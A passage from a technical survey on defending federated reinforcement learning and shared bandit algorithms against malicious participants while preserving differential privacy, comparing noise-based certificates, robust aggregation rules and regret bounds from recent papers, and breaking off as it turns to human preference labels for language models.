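A single false trajectory cannot ruin either policy. But a federated agent usually takes part in every round, and the guarantee at $\sigma = 1$ is almost useless after four rounds. For the running robots, one false trajectory can shift the update by 20 to 40 standard deviations, so the noise gives no useful guarantee.

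### What a noise-based certificate would require

None of the certificates discussed so far covers a noise-based defence for federated reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues' certificate relies on voting, and Xie and colleagues' noise-based certificate covers supervised models. The mathematics of the noise-based certificate would also apply to federated reinforcement learning if the server clipped every agent's update and added noise in each round, because the composition argument allows attackers to respond to each published policy. The difficulty is the amount of noise this would require.

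Fang and colleagues' Cart Pole agents each played 5,000 episodes in batches of 16, or about 312 rounds. An honest update has a total length of at most $C$ across all 386 of the policy's parameters. Suppose noisy training on honest data would average 80% of the maximum reward, and the operator wants to guarantee half of that. With one malicious agent out of 30, the server must add noise with a standard deviation of about $1.1C$ to every parameter in every round. With nine, the standard deviation must be $9.7C$.

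Over many rounds, some of this noise cancels out. In the best case, honest updates all have length $C$ and point the same way throughout training. Their sum is then 16 times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise in that direction when one agent is malicious, but less than twice when nine are. Real gradients change direction, so the ratio would be lower in actual training.

Under these assumptions, the ratio is $0.55/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of malicious agents. For a fixed $\alpha$, it does not depend on the number of rounds or agents. When 1% of agents are malicious, the ratio is 55, and the policy could still learn. At the 30% used in most of these experiments, noise strong enough to certify half the reward would probably prevent the policy from learning at all.

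## When every participant adds its own noise

Hospitals or competing companies may refuse to show a server their real updates, even if the server promises to add noise afterwards. Each participant can instead clip its own update and add noise before sending it. A malicious participant can skip this step, and the server then has to find the malicious updates among honest ones that noise has scattered.

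Almost all research on this problem concerns supervised learning. The geometry is the same for policies, but only some of the theory carries over.

### How noise hides a malicious update

Suppose 30 participants train a policy with 10,000 parameters. Each honest participant clips its update to a length of at most 1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every parameter. The noise vector has a length of about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, so each honest update reaches the server with a length of about 100, of which at most 1 is signal. Any two honest updates are about 141 apart.

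Averaging the 30 updates reduces the noise to a length of about 18. A trusted server with the same noise multiplier could instead add noise once, to the average, which would leave noise of length 3.3.

Once every participant adds noise, a malicious update of length 100 no longer stands out. Without the noise, it would be 100 times as long as any honest update, and the server could clip it to length 1. If it enters the average unclipped, it moves the result by about 3.3, while the signal from all the honest participants together moves it by at most 1. Clipping the noisy updates to length 1 on arrival doesn't solve this, because it would shrink the signal in each honest update to about 0.01. Researchers have shown that attackers can hide within privacy noise.

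The honest participants' noise also gives a poor guarantee against poisoning. In the average, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 per parameter, and a malicious update of length 100 can shift the average by about 19 times that amount. If the server clipped the updates and added the noise itself, the largest possible shift would be two standard deviations.

The guarantees of robust aggregation also weaken as the honest updates spread out. Noise raises their typical distance from the honest average to about 100. With one malicious update in five, the earlier bound on the geometric median's error is 2.67 times that distance, or about 267, while the signal in an update has a length of at most 1. Filters built for policy gradients, such as Fan and colleagues' FedPG-BR, have the same problem, since they would have to accept honest updates that lie much further apart.

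The effect appears even in small models. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, Nayak (2024) simulated 20 institutions, five of them malicious, that trained a classifier on artificial data with 24 features. With a trimmed mean and no noise, accuracy under attack was 77%. When the institutions added noise, it fell to 65%, slightly below the 68% that a plain average achieved under the same attack. About 70% of the examples belonged to one class, so always guessing that class would have been more accurate than either of these last two results.

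### Larger batches

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, were the first to state the conflict in theory. The robust rules they studied have a guarantee if

$$\frac{\text{spread of the honest gradients}}{\text{length of the true gradient}} \le k ,$$

where $k$ depends on the rule. For minimum-diameter averaging, $k = (n-f)/(\sqrt{8}f)$ with $n$ participants, $f$ of them malicious. With three malicious participants out of 30, the limit is 3.2. In the example above, the ratio is at least 100.

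A participant that only needs to protect single examples can reduce its noise by averaging more of them before adding it. In a batch of $b$ examples, changing one moves the average by at most $2C/b$. But the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters $d$, so the batch has to grow as well. If a share $\alpha$ of the participants is malicious, minimum-diameter averaging requires at least

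$$b = \frac{8\alpha\sqrt{d}}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} .$$

With 10,000 parameters, 10% malicious participants, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ per step, each participant needs about 670 examples at every step. For ResNet-50, a standard image model with 25.6 million parameters, each needs about 34,000. Both figures assume that the true gradient is as long as the clipping limit. A gradient one tenth as long requires ten times as many examples.

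Guerraoui and colleagues tested this on a phishing detector with only 69 parameters, trained by 11 participants, five of them malicious. With batches of 10, the noise alone seriously damaged training. With batches of 50, training worked under either the noise or the attack, but not both together. With batches of 500, it worked under both. They concluded that combining the two protections is impractical for large models, though not impossible.

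Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a robust rule may still work when the condition fails. The condition therefore couldn't show how much of the conflict was unavoidable.

### The three-way trade-off

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, answered that question with a lower bound. Each of $n$ participants holds $m$ records, and each honest participant protects every one of its records from the server and the other participants. Let $G$ measure how much the honest participants' gradients differ from one another. The error is the gap between the trained model's loss on the honest data and the lowest possible loss. In the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can reduce it below the order of

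$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}}_{\text{privacy}} + \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2}}_{\text{coupling}} + \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\,G^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

The error due to privacy comes only from the added noise and shrinks as more participants join. Disagreement between participants causes error even without noise, because the server can't distinguish an honest participant with unusual data from a malicious one. Collecting more records from each participant doesn't reduce this second error.

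The coupling error arises only when the method must provide both privacy and robustness. The server doesn't know who is honest, so its answer must be accurate for every group of $n-f$ participants that might be the honest ones. But an answer that is too accurate for all these groups would reveal too much about a single participant's records.

The proof of the privacy term requires a very small $\varepsilon$, below about 0.012 for 30 participants with 1,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues note that a slightly weaker bound holds without this condition.

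The coupling term is $f/d$ times the privacy term. With $f = 9$ malicious participants and $d = 10,000$ parameters, it is about 1,100 times smaller. So an ideal method would lose far more to the noise itself than to the conflict between noise and robustness. Common robust rules are much further from this ideal. For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, the best available bound multiplies the coupling term by $d$, making it nine times the privacy term in this example.

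To avoid this factor, Allouah and colleagues designed a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, or SMEA. For every possible group of $n-f$ updates, the server finds the direction in which the group is most spread out and measures the spread along it. It then averages the updates in the group for which this spread is smallest. This works because noise of length 100 is distributed over 10,000 directions, so the honest updates in the example have a spread of only about 20 even in the worst direction.

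The table applies the published guarantees to the example with 30 participants. It shows how far each rule's result can lie from the average of the honest updates.

| Rule | 1 malicious participant | 9 malicious participants |
|---|---|---|
| SMEA | 8 | 52 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 10 | 121 |
| Geometric median | 280 | 300 |
| For comparison: noise in the honest average | 19 | 22 |

SMEA can add less error than the honest participants' own noise when one participant is malicious, but more than twice as much as that noise when nine are.

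The full algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, also reduces the noise before it reaches the server. Each participant clips the gradient of every record in a batch, averages the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise. It then mixes the result into a running average of its earlier noisy gradients, known as momentum, and sends the updated average to the server. Noise from different rounds partly cancels in this average. If the average keeps 99% of its old value each round, the noise in each message falls to about 7% of its original length. The server combines the messages with SMEA.

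The algorithm's error matches the lower bound apart from a logarithmic factor, but only for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have a single minimum. The proof also assumes that gradients never exceed a known length. Like minimum-diameter averaging, SMEA is slow when there are many possible groups to compare.

*FED-DPROC* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar, 2025) compresses noisy updates with a random projection that approximately preserves the distances between them. This reduces communication and keeps the robust rule's guarantee, but because it preserves distances, it does not reduce the noise relative to the signal.

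### Weaker assumptions

The assumption of bounded gradients fails even for a simple quadratic loss. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (March 2026), Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues instead assume that the gradient changes smoothly with the parameters and that random errors in gradient estimates are rarely much larger than usual.

Ordinary clipping distorts every long gradient. If the true value is 5 and the limit is 1, the participant sends 1 every round. In Islamov and colleagues' method, the participant keeps an estimate and clips only the difference between its current momentum and that estimate. Each round, it adds a small fraction of the clipped difference to the estimate. If it added the full difference, the estimate would reach 5 after five rounds, and clipping would no longer matter. The server also adds only a small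 fraction of the noisy differences it receives, and this second use of momentum stops the noise from building up.

With high probability, the average squared length of the true gradient during training is at most on the order of $R + R^{2/3}$, where

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon\sqrt{h}} + \sqrt{c\alpha}\,\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{c\alpha} .$$

Here $h$ is the number of honest participants, and $c$ is smaller for better robust rules. The middle term again couples privacy and robustness. Islamov and colleagues call their analysis essentially tight because the bound has the same three parts as Allouah and colleagues' lower bound. However, the coupling term in their bound grows with $\sqrt{d}$, while the one in the lower bound doesn't depend on $d$. With nine malicious participants out of 30 and $c = 1$, their coupling term is 2.5 times the privacy term. The $\sqrt{d}$ factor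 may arise because their result is more general, covering losses that are not bowl-shaped and working with any standard robust rule.

In tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 20 honest participants trained two small neural networks while malicious participants attacked. The new method matched or beat SAFE-DSHB and a simpler clipping method in every setting. The values of $\varepsilon$ ranged from 3 to 23, and even $\varepsilon = 3$ lets one record change a probability by a factor of 20, so the tests don't show how the method performs under strict privacy.

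### When more noise reduces an error

Generalisation error is the gap between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on new data. In July 2026, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues showed that strong privacy noise can reduce this error (*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*). They analysed a version of SAFE-DSHB without momentum, for convex losses with bounded gradients.

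When the noise level $\sigma$ is low, the bound on generalisation error grows in proportion to $\sigma$, because scattered honest updates make it easier for malicious participants to influence the result. In the worst case, the malicious participants change their behaviour depending on whether a particular honest record is present. Strong noise prevents them from telling whether it is, and the bound then falls in proportion to $1/\sigma$. The bound switches from growing to falling when $\varepsilon$ is on the order of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, or about 3 for $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

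Boudou and colleagues tested this with seven participants, usually one of them malicious, and 200 records per honest participant. They kept the group small because SMEA is slow. As they increased the noise 256-fold, the generalisation error first rose and then fell on both artificial data and MNIST. They saw a similar pattern when they trained a neural network on photographs, a case the theory doesn't cover.

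This finding does little to resolve the conflict. Boudou and colleagues point out that practical privacy settings usually lie in the range where more noise makes generalisation worse. A small generalisation error also doesn't mean the model is good. If noise prevents a model from learning anything, it performs equally badly on old and new data, so its generalisation error is close to zero.

### Giving the noise back to a trusted server

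If participants can trust the server, most of the conflict disappears. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, published in November, study this case. They protect a participant's entire dataset rather than single records, and prove that the error in the squared gradient is at least on the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 + \Big(1+\frac{f}{n}\Big)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2} .$$

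The coupling penalty is now the $f/n$ inside the bracket. Since fewer than half the participants are malicious, it increases the privacy penalty by at most 50%. The number of records per participant doesn't appear, because in the worst case a participant's records are all identical.

The ByzULDP algorithm combines the participants' updates with a trimmed mean and then adds noise once. The combining rule determines the sensitivity, which is how far one participant can move the result, and higher sensitivity requires more noise. Suppose 500 participants report 0, 500 report 1, and one has yet to report. That last participant decides whether the median is 0 or 1. A trimmed mean that drops 250 values at each end averages the remaining 501, so the last participant can move it by only about 0.002, compared with 0.001 for a plain average. The trimmed mean therefore requires about twice as much noise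 as a plain average, and the median requires hundreds of times as much as the trimmed mean.

The server also keeps a running average of its noisy results. Without this average, Xiang and colleagues' error bound for neural networks grows without limit as training continues.

For strongly convex losses, the error that remains after long training matches the lower bound up to a factor that depends on how much the loss's curvature varies by direction. This assumes bounded gradients and a fixed share of malicious participants. The rest of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ rounds. For other losses, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the privacy term appears under a square root, so a value of 0.01 becomes 0.1. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap to the lower bound.

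They compare their result with CAFCOR, a 2025 method for an untrusted server in which honest participants coordinate their noise to reduce its effect on the average. When $f$ of $n$ participants are malicious and the model is large, the coupling term in CAFCOR's bound is $f$ times the privacy term, while in theirs it is $f/n$ times. With 250 malicious participants out of 1,000, these factors are 250 and 0.25, ignoring constants.

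Xiang and colleagues ran experiments of that size on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. Each participant held images from only two of the ten classes, and the malicious participants used four attacks. With privacy noise, the trimmed mean was consistently the most accurate defence, ahead of CAFCOR. Both kinds of median failed to reach useful accuracy because their high sensitivity required so much noise.

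The privacy guarantee covers changes in an honest participant's data, but not a malicious participant's choice of update. If the server also clipped every update on arrival, the same noise would limit the effect of both. The operator could then calculate a lower bound on performance, as described earlier for central noise.

### What carries over to policy gradients

Some researchers already use local noise in reinforcement learning. *Locally Private Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains one policy from the noisy gradients of agents in different environments. The paper uses "robust" to mean that the policy performs well across those environments, not that it withstands malicious agents.

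Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, combine clipping, local noise and a trimmed mean to train agents that control four connected electricity networks. They write that the noise "interacts smoothly" with the trimmed mean, because trimming removes outliers and the noise averages out to zero. This overlooks that the noise also spreads out the honest updates, which helps malicious ones survive the trimming. Their convergence claim requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be malicious, so with four participants, none can be. The malicious updates in their tests were also easy to spot, because their errors were 22 to 131 times as long as a normal update.

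The geometry of the first example applies unchanged to policies, because it depends only on the number of parameters, the clipping limit and the noise. Allouah and colleagues' lower bound also holds when participants train on stored data, because one hard case is enough to prove it. One such case is a task with one step per episode, where the action is a list of $d$ numbers and the reward is minus the squared distance between the action and a record drawn from the participant's data. The best action is the average of the honest participants' records, and estimating such an average is the problem used in the proof.

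The lower bound assumes a fixed number of records, but agents that play new episodes every round keep gathering data.

Clipping keeps the chance variation among honest policy gradients small compared with the noise in the example, but gradients that point in different directions still largely cancel. This can leave the true gradient much shorter than the clipping limit, which increases the number of episodes each agent must play. In the federated experiments, each agent played 16 episodes per round to train the 386-parameter Cart Pole policy. With 10% malicious agents and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, Guerraoui and colleagues' condition requires about 130 episodes per agent per round if the true gradient is as long as the clipping limit, and about 1,300 if it is a tenth as long.

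The matching rates for strongly convex losses don't apply, because the expected reward is not a bowl-shaped function of a policy's parameters. Islamov and colleagues' theorem fits better. It requires gradient estimates that are correct on average for the current parameters. Agents can obtain these by playing new episodes with the current policy, so data that change with the policy are not an obstacle in themselves. Algorithms such as PPO don't meet this requirement exactly, because they use the same episodes for several updates. The theorem also assumes a limit on the differences between participants only at the start of training, which suits agents whose experiences diverge as the policy reaches new states.

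Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a small gradient. The delivery agent stuck on the worse route could also have a small gradient, because it no longer collects the rewards that would correct it.

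## Linear bandits shared among agents

Most theorems about neural-network policies guarantee only a small gradient. In the simpler linear bandit problem, researchers can bound the reward that honest agents lose while malicious agents interfere.

A bandit problem is reinforcement learning with one step per episode. Each choice earns an immediate reward and has no effect on later situations. In a linear bandit, a list $x$ of $d$ features describes each option, and the expected reward is $\theta^* \cdot x$, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights. Suppose a film service describes films by how comic and how recent they are, and viewers' weights are (0.5, 0.3). A film with features (1, 0) earns 0.5 on average and one with features (0.6, 0.8) earns 0.54, so recommending the first adds 0.04 to the regret.

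Proofs are easier for linear bandits because a bad choice cannot lead the agent into unfamiliar states. Linear regression also gives an estimate and an error margin for every option, including untried ones. The standard algorithm picks the option with the highest plausible reward, which is the estimate plus the margin. It would have made the delivery agent in the first section try the left route again, because a single trip leaves a wide margin.

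Without attackers, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. If regret instead grows in proportion to $T$, the agent keeps losing reward at the same average rate.

### A median of summaries

Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits*, study a recommendation service that runs on many devices. Each agent chooses options for $L$ steps and then sends the server two summaries:

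$$U = \sum_t x_t x_t^\top, \qquad u = \sum_t r_t x_t .$$

The matrix $U$ records which combinations of features the agent tried, and $u$ records the resulting rewards. The server keeps running totals for each agent. It takes the geometric median of the matrices and, separately, of the vectors. It then adds a stabilising constant to the diagonal of the median matrix and solves for the weights, which all agents use for the next $L$ steps.

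The median works because honest agents draw their options from the same distribution, so their totals are similar. Communication follows a fixed schedule of about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, because a malicious agent could request updates constantly if agents were allowed to request them.

If fewer than half the agents are Byzantine, the regret per agent is at most on the order of $dT^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. After 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000, ten times $\sqrt{T}$. The extra regret comes from the difference between the median and the honest agents' mean, which can grow as $\sqrt{T}$ in the running totals. The stabilising constant has to be equally large, which widens the error margins to about $T^{1/4}$. Regret is roughly the margin times $\sqrt{T}$, so it grows as about $T^{3/4}$.

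The algorithm doesn't require the number of malicious agents as an input, but its bound stays at $T^{3/4}$ even when there are none. If the operator knows that the malicious share $\alpha$ is at most a quarter, the server can split the agents into three times as many groups as there are malicious agents. It averages within each group and takes the geometric median of the averages. The factor $T^{3/4}$ then becomes $\alpha^{1/4}T^{3/4} + \sqrt{T}$. The first term shrinks slowly as $\alpha$ falls, since $\alpha^{1/4}$ is still 0.32 when 1% of agents are malicious. Jadbabaie and colleagues leave open whether any method could do better than $T^{3/4}$ when $\alpha$ is unknown.

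### Noise on a tree

A second version of the algorithm adds differential privacy. After every round of messages, the server publishes new weights that depend on all the messages so far, so the first message affects every publication. If the server added fresh Gaussian noise to each of 1,024 running totals, the noise would have to be 32 times as large as for a single total.

The tree-based mechanism reduces this by adding noise to partial sums. With eight messages, the server computes noisy sums of messages 1–8, 1–4 and 5–8, of each consecutive pair, and of each single message. It gets the total of the first seven messages by adding the noisy sums for 1–4, 5–6 and 7. Each message enters only four sums. With 1,024 messages, each enters 11 sums and no total needs more than ten, so the noise in a total is at most about 10 times the single-total level instead of 32 times.

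An earlier method for federated bandits had the agents add this noise. Jadbabaie and colleagues have the server add it instead, because an attacker who controls an agent can remove that agent's noise.

The server adds noise to each agent's totals before taking the median. It discards any message longer than $L$, which limits how far one message can change a total. By the post-processing property, the median needs no further noise, so the high sensitivity that Xiang and colleagues warn about does not matter here.

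The noise raises the regret bound from $dT^{3/4}$ to about $d^{3/2}T^{3/4}/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With 20 features and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the bound increases ninefold, ignoring constants. Less frequent communication makes privacy harder to protect, because each message summarises more steps and needs more noise.

### Lying agents and falsified rewards

Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, obtain much lower regret without adding noise, but in an easier setting where the same agents are malicious throughout and all agents face the same options. The server tells each agent how often to try each option, collects the agents' estimates of the weights, and takes the median of the rewards these estimates imply for each option. It then eliminates options that fall below the best by a margin wide enough to allow for the attackers.

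With $N$ agents, the regret of each honest agent is at most on the order of

$$\Big(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\Big)\sqrt{dT} .$$

An agent working alone has a regret of about $\sqrt{dT}$. With 100 agents, ten of them malicious, cooperation reduces this to about a fifth. Mitra and colleagues also prove that any method that gives all agents the same action at each step must incur a loss of order $\alpha\sqrt{T}$, however many agents join.

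Regret can grow this slowly because the attackers' influence shrinks over time. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Once each honest agent has averaged 100 of them, the honest averages have a standard deviation of 0.1. If 10% of agents report enormous values, the median moves to about the 56th percentile of the honest averages, a shift of 0.014. After 10,000 rewards per agent, the shift is 0.0014.

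This protection disappears if attackers can falsify a share of everyone's rewards. Suppose users click on one advertisement 50% of the time and on another 58% of the time, and an attacker replaces 10% of the results. The attacker can add clicks for the first and remove them for the second, making the rates look like 55% and 52%. More data cannot correct this, because honest data from advertisements with those rates would look the same. The server loses 0.08 clicks per round for as long as it runs.

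The setting studied by Jadbabaie and colleagues lies between these two. An attacker may control an agent at some times and not at others, and the regret includes the agent's losses while the attacker does not control it. Agents that don't communicate can have regret proportional to $T$, because an agent with corrupted records cannot repair them alone.

### Local noise and a filter

Charisopoulos, Esfandiari and Mirrokni (2023), in *Robust and differentially private stochastic linear bandits*, study corrupted rewards when nobody trusts the server. An attacker replaces each observation with any value with probability $\alpha$, so about $\alpha T$ observations are false. The algorithm works in a small number of growing batches:

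1. The server chooses a few options whose features together cover all directions well, and has clients try them.
2. Each client adds Laplace noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ to its reward and reports the result. This provides the stated privacy if honest rewards lie between −1 and 1.
3. The server calculates what each report contributes to the regression and finds the direction in which these contributions vary most. If the variation exceeds a threshold, it randomly deletes a report, favouring those far from the average in that direction, and checks again.
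4. It estimates the weights from the remaining reports and eliminates options that are clearly worse than the best.

As printed, the algorithm calculates the threshold in step 3 from all the rewards it receives, including the false ones. A huge false reward then raises both the variation and the threshold. The variation can never exceed the threshold, so the filter deletes nothing. The server can avoid this by calculating the threshold from the expected size of honest reports, the quantity the proof bounds.

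When $\alpha$ is at most $1/d$, the regret is on the order of

$$\big(\sqrt{dT} + T\sqrt{\alpha d}\big)\Big(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Over a million rounds with 10 features, 1% corruption and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, ordinary learning adds about 3,000 to the loss and privacy adds 6,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Corruption adds 316,000 without noise. Noise adds another 632,000 because the filter has to tolerate more extreme reports when honest ones are noisy, so false reports can do more damage. The total is nearly half of the largest possible loss, which is 2 per round.

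In a second version, one client handles all the trials of an option, averages the rewards and adds noise once. The privacy term then hardly grows with $T$, but the corruption term becomes $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\alpha}\,T$. In the same example, that term exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

### One limit for noise and attackers

*On Private and Robust Bandits* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023; not the group behind COPA) studies $K$ separate options without features. The rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values occasionally occur, as with investment returns. They are also subject to Huber corruption, in which each reward comes from an arbitrary bad distribution with probability $\alpha$. A trusted server sets to zero every reward whose absolute value exceeds a limit $M$, averages $n$ rewards and adds Laplace noise of scale $2M/(n\varepsilon)$.

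The limit $M$ determines both the noise and the attacker's reach. If the $k$-th power of an honest reward's size averages at most 1, the error in the average is on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{M}{n\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{M^{k-1}} + \alpha M .$$

These terms are the errors from chance, noise, truncating honest rewards, and the attacker. With 10,000 rewards, $k=2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 1% corruption, the best truncation limit is about 10, which makes the noise term 0.002 and the last two terms 0.1 each. An operator concerned only with privacy would choose a limit of about 70, which balances noise against truncation at 0.014 each but would let the attacker shift the average by 0.7.

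Each batch is twice as long as the last, and the server bases its estimates only on the latest one. A reward thus affects a single published estimate, and no tree is needed. The regret is on the order of

$$\sqrt{KT} + \Big(\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{1-1/k}T^{1/k} + T\alpha^{1-1/k},$$

which matches a lower bound apart from logarithms and a term that matters less as $T$ grows. Privacy and corruption add separate costs here, unlike in Charisopoulos and colleagues' bound.

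In simulations with five options and 100,000 rounds, Wu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier private algorithm that sets its truncation limits without accounting for corruption. Both satisfied differential privacy. As corruption rose from 2% to 10%, the earlier algorithm's regret increased sharply, while the new method's changed little. The attack was weak, though, because false rewards came from the same distribution for every option, which narrows the differences between options but doesn't change their order.

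### Corruption before or after the noise

The timing of an attack matters a great deal in locally private bandits. *Locally Private and Robust Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhou and Zhang, 2024) compares attackers who falsify a reward before the client adds noise with attackers who change the report afterwards. Each client randomly rounds its reward to $+1$ or $-1$ without changing the expected value, then applies randomised response, which sometimes flips the sign. The server multiplies each report by $(e^\varepsilon+1)/(e^\varepsilon-1)$ to correct for the flips.

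At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this multiplier is about 4.1. Suppose the true average is 0 and an attacker controls 1% of the data. If the attacker changes rewards to $+1$ before the client adds noise, the estimate rises by 0.01, because the client still flips some of the false answers. If the attacker instead changes the noisy reports to $+1$, the estimate rises by 0.041, or by 0.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

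Zhou and Zhang prove that this penalty is unavoidable. For bounded rewards, corruption adds about $\alpha T$ to the regret if it occurs before the noise is added and about $\alpha T/\varepsilon$ if it occurs after. They also note that Charisopoulos and colleagues' bound, which covers the later attack, grows with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, whereas growth with $\alpha$ is achievable for separate options. At 1% corruption, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is ten times $\alpha$.

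The table compares the bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The first two rows give the regret per agent. The rows for separate options assume bounded rewards. Where the server adds the noise, participants must trust it with their real data.

| Work | What attackers control | Who adds noise | Regret without noise | Regret with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jadbabaie and colleagues | Fewer than half the agents | Server | $dT^{3/4}$ | $d^{3/2}T^{3/4}/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |
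| Mitra and colleagues | A share $\alpha$ of agents | Nobody | $(\alpha+1/\sqrt{N})\sqrt{dT}$ | – |
| Charisopoulos and colleagues | A share $\alpha$ of reports, after noise | Clients | $\sqrt{dT}+T\sqrt{\alpha d}$ | $(\sqrt{dT}+T\sqrt{\alpha d})(1+1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Wu and colleagues | A share $\alpha$ of rewards, before noise | Server | $\sqrt{KT}+\alpha T$ | $\sqrt{KT}+K/\varepsilon+\alpha T$ |
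| Zhou and Zhang | A share $\alpha$ of rewards, before noise | Clients | $\sqrt{KT}+\alpha T$ | $\sqrt{KT}/\varepsilon+\alpha T$ |
| Zhou and Zhang | A share $\alpha$ of reports, after noise | Clients | $\sqrt{KT}+\alpha T$ | $\sqrt{KT}/\varepsilon+\alpha T/\varepsilon$ |

### Whether the noise protects the agents

In all these algorithms, the robustness comes from the median, the filter or the truncation, and the noise provides only privacy. Removing the noise improves every bound in the table that includes noise. Wu and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion, since the earlier algorithm had noise and still did badly.

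Differential privacy limits the influence of false data, but Jadbabaie and colleagues' guarantee covers only one message. A malicious agent sends about 100 messages over 10,000 steps, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per message weakens to a useless $\varepsilon = 10$ for all of them together.

Adding more noise could reduce rewards more than the corruption does. Suppose an operator with a trusted server and rewards between 0 and 1 wants the combined $\varepsilon$ of all $\alpha T$ false rewards to be 1. Each reward then needs $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha T)$, and the noise term $K/\varepsilon$ in Wu and colleagues' bound becomes $K\alpha T$. With five options, this is five times the $\alpha T$ that corruption adds without any noise. The noise would guarantee only that the attacker cannot push the average reward below 37% of its clean value.

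Central noise could still help against a small, targeted attack. A regret bound limits only the total loss, so an attacker could get one harmful product recommended to a few users without exceeding the bound. None of these papers tests this use.

### Recent work and longer episodes

Newer bandit results mostly improve either robustness or privacy. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) removes the server and nearly preserves each honest agent's benefit from cooperation despite Byzantine agents. *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits* (2025) studies rewards that can change arbitrarily between rounds. Learning remains possible even when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/\sqrt{T}$ (0.01 for 10,000 rounds) if the noise is added centrally, but not if it is added locally.

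Robust estimates also work in problems with several steps per episode if the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. In the online algorithm of Chen and colleagues, agents report averages and visit counts for each state and action. The server calculates an error margin around each average, finds the largest group of agents whose ranges all overlap, and combines their averages. The server also caps the largest counts so that an agent can't gain influence by greatly exaggerating its number of visits. The algorithm needs only about $\log T$ rounds of communication and has a better regret bound than Jadbabaie and colleagues' method, but it assumes that the same agents are malicious throughout.

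Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, published in October, extend this kind of guarantee to Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. Agents usually update their estimates after every step. Here each agent instead collects a long batch of experience and uses it to calculate one precise update, which leaves attackers less room to hide. The server combines the updates with a trimmed mean. If each of $N$ agents collects $T$ samples, the error is on the order of

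$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda T}}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \alpha\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of time that agents spend on the rarest combination of state and action. The factor in brackets is the same as in Mitra and colleagues' bandit bound, and a lower bound nearly matches the result. In *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026), Maity and Mitra had a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha}$ instead of $\alpha$ and needed a simulator that could sample every state and action on demand. The new method can learn from ordinary trajectories, but agents must keep visiting every state and action, including bad ones. The bound therefore covers the accuracy of the final estimates and not the reward lost while learning.

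Neither of these methods adds noise, and the private algorithms for longer episodes assume honest participants. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (November 2026) proves a regret bound of about $H^2S^2\sqrt{AK}/\varepsilon$ for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions. This improves on the previous bound by a factor of $H\sqrt{A}$, or 20 for ten steps and four actions. For larger models, *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* obtains regret of order $K^{3/5}$ with noise added centrally, and finds fundamental gaps in recent claims of better rates for linear models. Zhou and Zhang had found a similar flaw in an earlier regret bound for locally private bandits. They list reinforcement learning that is both locally private and robust as future work.

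## Human preference labels and language models

Researchers have since combined local privacy with robustness for language models that learn from human preferences. Each contribution is a rater's yes-or-no answer to whether the first of two replies to a prompt is better. A rater cannot exaggerate such an answer, so it does not need clipping, and randomised response is the natural way to add local noise.

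### From comparisons to a policy

Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every reply $a$ has a hidden reward $r(a)$ and raters prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} .$$

If 60% of raters prefer $a$, the two rewards differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the labels. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

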